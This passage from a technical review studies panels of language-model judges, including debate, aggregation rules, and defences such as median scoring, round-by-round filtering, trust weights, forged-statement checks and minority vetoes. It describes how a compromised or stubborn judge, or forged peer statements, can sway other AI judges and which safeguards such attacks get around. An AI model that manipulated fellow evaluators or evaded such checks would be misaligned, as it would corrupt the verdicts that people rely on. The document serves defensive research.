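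The experiment also shows how much one member can influence a panel. Ma and colleagues replaced the usual critic with a model whose internals they had modified so that the order of the answers no longer affected it. After debating this critic for three rounds, GPT-4o mini kept 83% of its MT-Bench verdicts when the answers swapped places, compared with 65% when it debated another copy of itself. The same critic made little difference when its judgment was one of several that a meta-judge read. A direct exchange can thus spread one judge's strengths as well as its flaws, while a meta-judge reduces the influence of both.

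### A proof that debate helps, and the judge it leaves out

Hu and colleagues are more favourable to exchange, and offer a proof that debate gives more correct verdicts than a majority vote on the judges' first answers. In their model, every task has one correct "concept", or way of understanding it, and several wrong ones. Each judge assigns a probability to every concept. After each round, it uses the judges' responses to update these probabilities by Bayes' rule, then answers according to the updated probabilities. The theorem requires at least one first response that is more likely under the correct concept than under any other.

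The theorem doesn't apply to a panel with a stubborn judge, because its assumptions rule out a judge that never updates. A judge would ignore its peers only if it were completely certain of one concept from the start or regarded their responses as uninformative. The first is impossible in the model because every concept starts with a positive probability. The second is impossible because right answers are more likely under the correct concept, so responses always carry some information. A compromised judge breaks the model in another way, because an attacker chooses its responses to mislead while the other judges treat them as honest evidence.

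The argument also has a gap when all the judges are honest. Suppose seven judges consider two concepts about equally likely. Each right answer doubles the odds in favour of the correct concept, and each wrong answer halves them. If one judge answers correctly and six don't, the odds become 2/2⁶, or 32 to 1 against the correct concept. The theorem's condition holds, yet nearly all the judges are convinced of the wrong concept after the exchange. With six right answers and one wrong one, the odds are 32 to 1 in favour. In this model, a lone stubborn judge would do most harm when the others were split, because the number of judges on each side matters more than one judge's persistence.

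The proof also assumes that a majority vote is about as accurate as an average judge. But if seven independent judges are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 71% of the time, so debate would have to be right more than 71% of the time, rather than 60%, to beat the vote.

Hu and colleagues ran each debate with seven copies of one model for up to ten rounds. Debate was more accurate than the majority vote in 15 of 22 combinations of model and dataset, less accurate in six and equal in one. The average gain across all 22 was 0.3 percentage points, and individual results ranged from a loss of 7.8 points to a gain of 4.1. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the only proprietary model, gained on all six datasets, by about two points on average, so debate may help more when the judges are capable.

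On one of the datasets, most panels were unanimous by the second round, some with all seven judges right and others with all seven wrong. This is the result to expect from the seven-judge example, because exchanging scores strengthens whichever side starts ahead.

Hu and colleagues also tried an older form of debate in which models argue for opposing sides and a judge decides. It was less accurate than the majority vote on all five datasets they tested and less accurate than a single model on four. They suggest that this format gives flawed arguments an equal chance to persuade. Song and colleagues' strict and lenient roles may have a similar weakness, because the instructions in both designs assign each participant a side in advance.

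### Exchange compared with independent scoring

Few studies compare panels that exchange views with panels that don't. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested both on 650 questions with six answers each. They mainly measured how often a judge's preference between two answers changed when the answers swapped places. They used an easy set, with answers of very different quality, and a hard set, with answers from the same model.

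Independent panels of three different models were slightly more stable than their best member. For the weaker of two panels, the rate of unstable preferences fell from 13.3% to 11.6% on the easy set and from 41.5% to 40.0% on the hard one. ChatEval-style debates were much less stable than a single judge. With Qwen3-4B, debate raised the rate from 12.9% to 33.4% on the easy set and from 38.6% to 65.1% on the hard one. Debates were still less stable than a single judge after using one round instead of two, changing a role or letting the judges speak simultaneously.

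The one apparent exception was Qwen3-30B on the hard set, where debate lowered the rate from 64.9% to 51.8%. However, in the same study's main comparison of models, Qwen3-30B had a rate of 41.3% on that set without debate. Compared with that figure, debate made Qwen3-30B less stable too.

These results favour independent scoring, but the independent panels combined different models while the debates used several copies of one model, so a lack of variety in the debates could explain part of the difference. Like Ma and colleagues, Feng and colleagues measure stability rather than accuracy in this test.

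*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that two multi-agent methods did not consistently outperform existing judges on software engineering tasks such as summarising code. In *JudgePanel*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a single model to imitate a panel's discussion. To train the model to avoid harmful discussion, their scoring system gives its strongest efficiency penalty when discussion turns a correct first majority into a wrong verdict.

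*Thumb on the scale* (2026) shows more clearly how little one judge can matter without persuasion. Its panel took the median of four judges' rulings, and removing one judge and recalculating the median changed the outcome in 3.8% of 1,511 cases. That figure partly reflects the choice of the median, and the removed judges weren't trying to mislead anyone.

### The missing experiment with a frozen judge

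No published experiment appears to have held one judge's scores constant in a panel that exchanges scores and measured how much the other judges changed theirs. The strict judge in Song and colleagues' study could always revise its scores, and the critic in Ma and colleagues' study wrote a new assessment each round. The groups that included a truly stubborn agent answered questions instead of scoring work.

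The closest substitute for a direct test is to show a judge a fixed score once. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 texts from 0 to 5. The texts merited scores between 3 and 5. In one condition, the prompt presented the text as a revision and included a score for an earlier attempt. That score was actually a random number below 4.

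This information lowered the average score for seven of the eight models. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores fell by 0.71 points, GPT-4.1's by 0.41 and Llama 3.3 70B's by only 0.03. The random scores averaged about 2, so if the texts would otherwise have received about 4, these drops correspond to realized weights of roughly 0.35, 0.2 and 0.01. Small shifts also changed many pass/fail decisions. With a pass mark of 4, Claude's pass rate fell by 22 percentage points.

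The responses didn't look much like averaging, though. In a closer analysis of selected models, adding the information changed the scores noticeably, but the specific low number in the prompt mattered comparatively little. This pattern was clearest in GPT-4.1. Under averaging, a 0 should lower a judge's score much more than a 3. If peers' scores work the same way, an attacker would gain little by giving an extreme score instead of a moderately low one. Kapetanovic and colleagues also found that telling the judge to disregard the information didn't reduce its total effect on scores.

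This result doesn't establish what a stubborn panel member would do. The judge saw the score only once and took it for an earlier evaluation, not a colleague's current opinion. The prompt also mentioned a revision and an attempt number, either of which could have caused the shift.

A persistent dissenter had much less effect in *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026), which simulated a jury based on the film *12 Angry Men*. Every run had a juror who recognisably played the film's lone dissenter, but the other jurors didn't change their votes in response. Most juries failed to reach a verdict. Only Llama 4 Scout produced a verdict and had several jurors switch in succession. However, the jurors voted guilty or not guilty and didn't give scores.

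Song and colleagues could test a stubborn judge with a small change to their set-up, by having software repeat the strict judge's first scores in every round. With two judges, the result might look much like what they already found, because even a complete takeover by the strict judge would lower the panel's essay average by only 0.17 points, from 2.90 to 2.73.

A panel of five neutral judges, one of them frozen, would be a better test because the theories' predictions would differ more. After four rounds of equal averaging, the frozen judge would have 67% of the weight in the outcome. It would have about 33% if the others kept half their weight on their first scores, and 20% if they ignored it.

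## How the final score is computed, and which safeguards limit one judge

The predicted shares of 67%, 33% and 20% for the frozen judge assume that the panel reports the plain mean of its final scores. Other rules can give one judge less influence, but only if that judge hasn't already moved the others. The effect of these rules is easiest to see in panels whose judges are never shown each other's scores.

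### One bad score in a panel without exchange

When N judges score independently and the panel reports the mean, one judge can move the result by at most the width of the scale divided by N. On a scale from 1 to 10, the limit is 1.8 points in a panel of five and 0.18 points in a panel of fifty.

Suppose one judge on a panel of N returns corrupted scores with probability α, these scores average q, and the right score is y. The expected mean is then off by α(q − y)/N. If scores must lie between 0 and a maximum K, this error can't exceed αK/N, so the limit shrinks as judges are added. Acharya and colleagues prove that one such judge gives the mean "unbounded bias", however large the panel, but that result applies only if the software accepts scores of any size. The same paper defines scores as lying between 0 and K.

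Rejecting impossible scores is an easy safeguard, but a 1.8-point shift can still flip a verdict. The median (the middle score) limits one judge's influence further, as does the trimmed mean, which drops a fixed number of the highest and lowest scores and averages the rest. Suppose four ordinary judges give 9, 8, 7 and 6, and the trimmed mean drops one score at each end.

| Fifth judge's score | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean |
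|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.2 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

Whatever score the fifth judge gives, the median and the trimmed mean stay between 7 and 8, but the judge can still move them within that range. When the judge's score lies between 7 and 8, it is the median, so changing it within that range moves the median by the same amount. Changes outside that range have no effect on the median. The trimmed mean moves by one third of any change between 6 and 9 and is unaffected by changes outside that range.

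A trimmed mean protects against only as many compromised judges as the number of scores it drops at each end. If two of five judges give 2 and the others give 8, dropping one score at each end leaves 2, 8 and 8, which average 6, while the median of all five scores is still 8. *LLM-FACETS* (2026), a tool for evaluating language models, offers the mean, the median, a trimmed mean and a weighted score, and reports the spread of the judges' scores as a sign of disagreement.

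### The geometric median

Under many rubrics, each judge gives several scores, such as one for accuracy and one for clarity. Acharya and colleagues combine the judges' sets of scores with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the sets. With a single criterion, this is the ordinary median.

Software finds the geometric median by repeated averaging. It starts at the mean and gives each judge a weight of 1 divided by the distance between that judge's scores and the current estimate. The weighted average becomes the next estimate. With four 8s and a 2, the first estimates are 6.8, 7.65, 7.91 and 7.98. They approach 8 because the weight on the 2 keeps falling relative to the weight on the 8s.

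The geometric median helps most when a compromised judge's scores look odd only in combination. Suppose the right scores on two criteria are 2.5 and 2.5. Two ordinary judges give (2, 2) and (3, 3), and a compromised one gives (0, 5). The mean is 1.18 points from the right answer. Taking the median of each criterion separately gives (2, 3), which is 0.71 points away, while the geometric median is about (2.2, 2.8), which is 0.41 points away.

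Acharya and colleagues tested panels of three models, drawn from a pool of thirteen, on three sets of rated answers, and corrupted a random fraction of the individual judgments. On one set, rated from 0 to 4, they corrupted 30% of the judgments by setting each criterion at random to the lowest or highest mark. The geometric median of a panel of small models had a typical error of 1.18, compared with 1.45 for the mean of the same scores. Mistral Large 3, which is about 18 times as large as that whole panel, had an error of 1.55 on its own under the same corruption. With no corruption, the geometric median increased the error by at most 6.4%.

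The most dramatic comparison is less informative. When the corrupted scores lay far outside the scale, the mean's error reached about 4,951, while the geometric median's was about 9.2. But with five criteria scored from 0 to 4, two sets of valid scores can be at most about 8.9 apart, so a simple range check would have produced a smaller error than either method.

The choice of rule made little difference when the corrupted scores were all zeros, which is how the software scores badly formatted output. One reason is that a panel of three can tolerate only one failure. If two judges return zeros, the middle score is zero.

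Whether the median or the mean is more accurate depends on how often judges fail. Suppose each of three judges independently returns a zero in 30% of cases and the right score, D, in the rest. Exactly one judge fails in 44% of cases, which leaves the median exactly right and the mean off by a third of D. Two or three judges fail in 22% of cases, and the median is then off by all of D. Overall, the mean has the lower average squared error, about 0.16D² against 0.22D² for the median. At a failure rate of 10%, the median has the lower error, 0.028D² against 0.040D². The failure rates that Acharya and colleagues observed were mostly below 10%.

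Larger panels can tolerate more failures, as long as fewer than half the judges are compromised. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) also combines evaluators' scores by geometric median and depends on an honest majority.

### Judges that fail together

An honest majority is less reassuring if the judges share weaknesses. If three judges each fail independently in 10% of cases, two or more fail together in 2.8% of cases. If they always fail together, all three fail in 10% of cases, and neither kind of median helps in any of them. A panel of five copies of one model may therefore be no better protected than a single judge against a prompt that misleads that model.

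Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often different models make the same mistakes. Nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The effective number of independent votes in a panel of n judges is

n / (1 + (n − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With φ = 0.39, the nine judges supplied 2.18 effective votes. Five judges already supplied 1.96, and no number of similar judges could exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6.

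All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member and the about 94% that independent judges with the same error rates would have reached. Established methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of such gaps between real panels and independent judges, even when they could use the correct answers. When all nine judges agreed, the panel was still wrong on 9% of items.

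These figures concern accuracy. Adding judges also protects against an isolated fault in one judge, even when it does little for accuracy. In a plain mean, one judge has half the weight in a panel of two but only a ninth in a panel of nine, however similar the other eight are. If the five-judge panel had a sixth member who also gave 8, the mean of the first scores would rise from 6.8 to 7.0, and the work would pass.

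The choice of which judges to add also matters. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges from four model families compared answers written by models from the same four families. Each judge supported its own family's answers 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more than the other judges did. Changing the mix of judges altered 18.5% of the outcomes compared with a panel that represented all four families equally. Adding several judges from one family may reduce the influence of any single judge while giving that family's preferences more weight.

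### A robust rule can come too late

The median protects the panel because most judges' scores are still their own. That may no longer be true once judges have exchanged scores. The three rules give the following results for the five-judge panel under DeGroot averaging.

| Final rule | First scores | After 1 round | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.8 | 5.8 | 2.5 |
| Median | 8.0 | 6.8 | 2.6 |
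| Trimmed mean | 8.0 | 6.8 | 2.6 |

The median starts 1.2 points above the mean but ends only about 0.1 points above it, because by round 10 the four ordinary judges are at 2.6 and the stubborn judge's 2 is no longer an outlier. The standard deviation of the scores also falls, from 2.4 points to 0.26, so a tool that flags disagreement would treat the final scores as a firm consensus.

If the ordinary judges keep some weight on their first scores, taking the median at the end instead of the mean reduces the stubborn judge's influence. The median removes the stubborn judge's own score from the result, but not its effect on the other judges' scores. With a 10% weight on first scores, the stubborn judge's long-run share of the outcome falls from 71% under the mean to 64% under the median. With a 50% weight, it falls from 33% to 17%. The median therefore helps most in panels where the stubborn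 judge already has less influence.

### Filtering scores inside each round

Networks of devices that average each other's readings have the same problem. *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) proposed removing extreme values before every averaging step.

Let F be the number of compromised judges that the designer wants to tolerate. In each round, an ordinary judge drops the F highest scores above its own, or all of them if there are fewer than F. It does the same with the F lowest scores below its own. It then averages its own score with the remaining ones.

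With F = 1, the four ordinary judges in the five-judge panel drop the stubborn judge's 2 every round and stay at 8. If they start at 9, 8, 7 and 6, they move to 7.5, 7, 7 and 7 after one round and settle on 7. If the stubborn judge had given 10 instead of 2, they would have settled on 8. Changing the stubborn judge's score by eight points moves the others by one point here, however many rounds they exchange scores.

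A compromised judge cannot pull the others outside the range of the ordinary judges' scores. Each ordinary judge drops the F highest and F lowest scores, which include any compromised score above or below all the ordinary ones. This also stops the gradual attack that works against a fixed tolerance, in which a compromised judge always keeps its score just close enough for the others to include it. The filter drops scores by rank, regardless of the distance between them, so it removes the lowest score even if that score is only slightly lower than the rest.

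However, the filter needs a well-connected panel. LeBlanc and colleagues give an example with eight members in two groups of four, where each member reads everyone in its own group and two members of the other. If F is 2 and the groups start at 8 and 4, each member drops the only two scores that differ from its own, so no score ever changes, even though all eight members are honest.

Such deadlocks cannot occur and the ordinary judges are certain to agree if and only if every pair of separate groups of judges meets one of two conditions. Either all the members of one group each read at least F + 1 judges outside their own group, or at least F + 1 members of the two groups combined do. This assumes that the whole panel has at most F compromised judges and that each of them shows everyone the same score. If the limit of F applies only to the judges that each member reads, *r-Robustness and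 (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017) gives a stronger condition that is sufficient, which is that in every such pair, at least one group has a member who reads at least 2F + 1 judges outside it.

A panel in which every judge reads every other judge meets the condition for F compromised judges in total whenever they are fewer than half of the panel, but a star, in which the leaves read only the hub, does not. With F = 1, a leaf in a star drops the hub's score whenever it differs from its own. This stops the hub from influencing the leaves, but it also prevents the leaves from using any information the hub provides.

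Filtering has a serious drawback when the outlier is right. If the work in the five-judge example deserves a 2, the filter keeps the other judges at 8 permanently, while plain averaging would have brought them to the right score. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) points out that an honest agent can be an outlier because it saw information the others did not. A judge would be in this position if it alone checked an essay's sources and found an invented one.

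A designer might try to avoid this by filtering out extreme scores while passing on the reasons behind them, but that could remove much of the protection. In Song and colleagues' experiment with strict and lenient judges, the strict judge gained influence when software hid the scores and left only the reasons.

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adapts the filter to written answers. Each agent rates its own answer and its neighbours' answers from 0 to 1 for correctness. It discards up to F neighbours' answers that it rated below its own, starting with the lowest, and revises its answer using the rest. An unusual answer can therefore survive if the other agents find it convincing.

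They compared the filter with an earlier method that relies on agents' stated confidence, using groups of four strong agents, two weaker ones and one attacker that always claimed full confidence. On 30 commonsense questions, in groups where every agent read all the others, the strong agents' accuracy fell from 85% to 17% with the earlier method but only from 83% to 82% with the filter. On 100 mathematics problems, it fell from 81% to 50% with the earlier method and from 81% to 78% with the filter. The weaker agents' accuracy on those problems rose from 26% to 34% with the filter.

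An agent can check the answers to these tasks, which makes bad answers easier to recognise. But judges who have all given an essay an 8 may rate a colleague's case for a 2 as incorrect because they all missed the same flaw. The filter could then behave much like the numerical one when applied to scoring.

### Weighting judges by their record

A judge's past accuracy is another way to tell a good dissenter from a bad one. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, the system's owner gave the agents some questions with known answers and recorded how often each agent answered correctly before seeing its peers' answers. Software then attached a trust weight to each agent's messages, and the other agents were prompted to follow highly weighted peers instead of the simple majority.

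The warm-up version set the weights from ten questions and then kept them fixed. Each weight was the agent's accuracy squared, so an agent that was right 80% of the time received 0.64. The sparse version started every agent at a weight of 0.5 and updated it on a random fifth of the later questions. The table gives the attacker's success rate, averaged over the three network positions and both sets of questions.

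| Model | No defence | Sparse updates | Warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

The warm-up weights at least halved the attacker's success rate for every model. The sparse updates also worked well for most models, but with MiniMax-M2.5 the attacker succeeded more often than with no defence. If the owner sets trust once and then freezes it, it can't adjust when an agent's behaviour later changes. Continued updates only partly fixed this weakness.

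In the averaging models, trust weights appear to work best when judges also keep some weight on their first scores. In the five-judge panel with a 10% weight on first scores, cutting the attention that the ordinary judges give the stubborn judge from 20% to 5% lowers its share of the outcome from 71% to 45%. With no weight on first scores, the stubborn judge still comes to determine the outcome after the same cut, but more slowly.

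In *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh, 2025), the agents' credibility weights change after every question. The group receives a reward between −1 and 1 for its final answer, and software raises or lowers each agent's credibility in proportion to its contribution. In the main tests, three of the five agents were adversarial, so neither the median nor filtering could help. With Qwen2.5 7B on school mathematics problems, the weights raised accuracy from about 65% to 75.5%, but in one combination of model and task they lowered it by 7 points.

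The system can tolerate a dishonest majority because the rewards carry information from outside the group, which in these tests came from GPT-4o mini acting as an external judge. An evaluation panel would need a similar trusted source, such as a sample of essays marked by humans. If another AI judge supplied the rewards, that judge could end up deciding the outcome.

### Keeping the blind first scores

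The software needs no outside information to save the scores that judges give before any exchange. If the median of those blind scores is 8 and the panel reports 2.6 after ten rounds, the software can flag the result for a human to examine. The gap shows that the exchange changed the outcome, but not which number is right.

Shu (2026), in *Forged Peer Judgments Mislead Multimodal LLM Judge Panels*, used blind answers to check what judges were told about their colleagues. Seven judges from different companies each decided which of two answers about an image was better. Before the final verdict, some judges read a statement about the image attributed to another panel member. Fabricated wrong statements overturned 35.4% of initially correct verdicts, compared with 23.6% for wrong statements that panel members had really made. Whether the same text was presented as a judge's own earlier statement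 or as a colleague's made no measurable difference.

Shu's defence uses software to compare each quoted statement with the majority position in the other judges' blind answers. If the two conflict, the software discards the statement and keeps the judge's original verdict. On the larger of two datasets, this blocked 84.9% of the fabricated wrong statements but also 4.9% of the genuine correct ones. The average loss of accuracy from fabricated statements fell from 20.3 percentage points to 0.5.

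The low rate of wrongly blocked statements depends on the majority usually being right. When most judges share a mistake, the check discards the statement that could correct it. Using the check only to flag cases for review would avoid this but would require more human work.

### Rules that let a minority decide

The median, LeBlanc and colleagues' filter and Shu's check all favour the majority over a lone dissenter, which is a poor choice if judges tend to miss flaws. *Beyond Consensus: Mitigating the Agreeableness Bias in LLM Judge Evaluations* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) found this tendency in fourteen models that judged feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. The models accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

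The remedy was a minority veto, which rejects a piece of feedback if at least four of the fourteen judges flag it. According to the project page, AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, the largest error in the estimates of the models' quality was 14.8% with majority voting and 2.8% with the veto. The veto also worked better when judgments were missing or badly formatted, as roughly 10% were. Using five sets of human-marked feedback to correct for each judge's measured bias reduced the largest error further, to 1.2%.

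To see why such a low threshold can work, suppose each of the fourteen judges independently flags 25% of invalid feedback and 4% of valid feedback. A majority vote, which requires at least eight flags, would catch only 1% of invalid pieces. Requiring at least four flags would catch 48% of them and wrongly reject only 0.2% of valid pieces. Real judges' errors are correlated, so the actual rates would differ.

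A veto is meant to give a few judges more power, and its threshold determines how much power a single judge has. If one of the fourteen judges were compromised and flagged everything, the panel in this calculation would wrongly reject 1.4% of valid feedback instead of 0.2%. If that judge never flagged anything, the panel would catch 42% of invalid feedback instead of 48%. But if one flag were enough for a veto, the compromised judge could reject everything. Even with fourteen honest judges, the panel would reject 44% of valid feedback at that threshold.

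The veto, like the median, has to use the blind first scores. Suppose the five-judge panel fails the work when at least two judges score it below 7. Before any exchange, only the stubborn judge scores it below 7, so the work passes. After one round of exchange, all five scores are below 7, and the work fails under the same rule.
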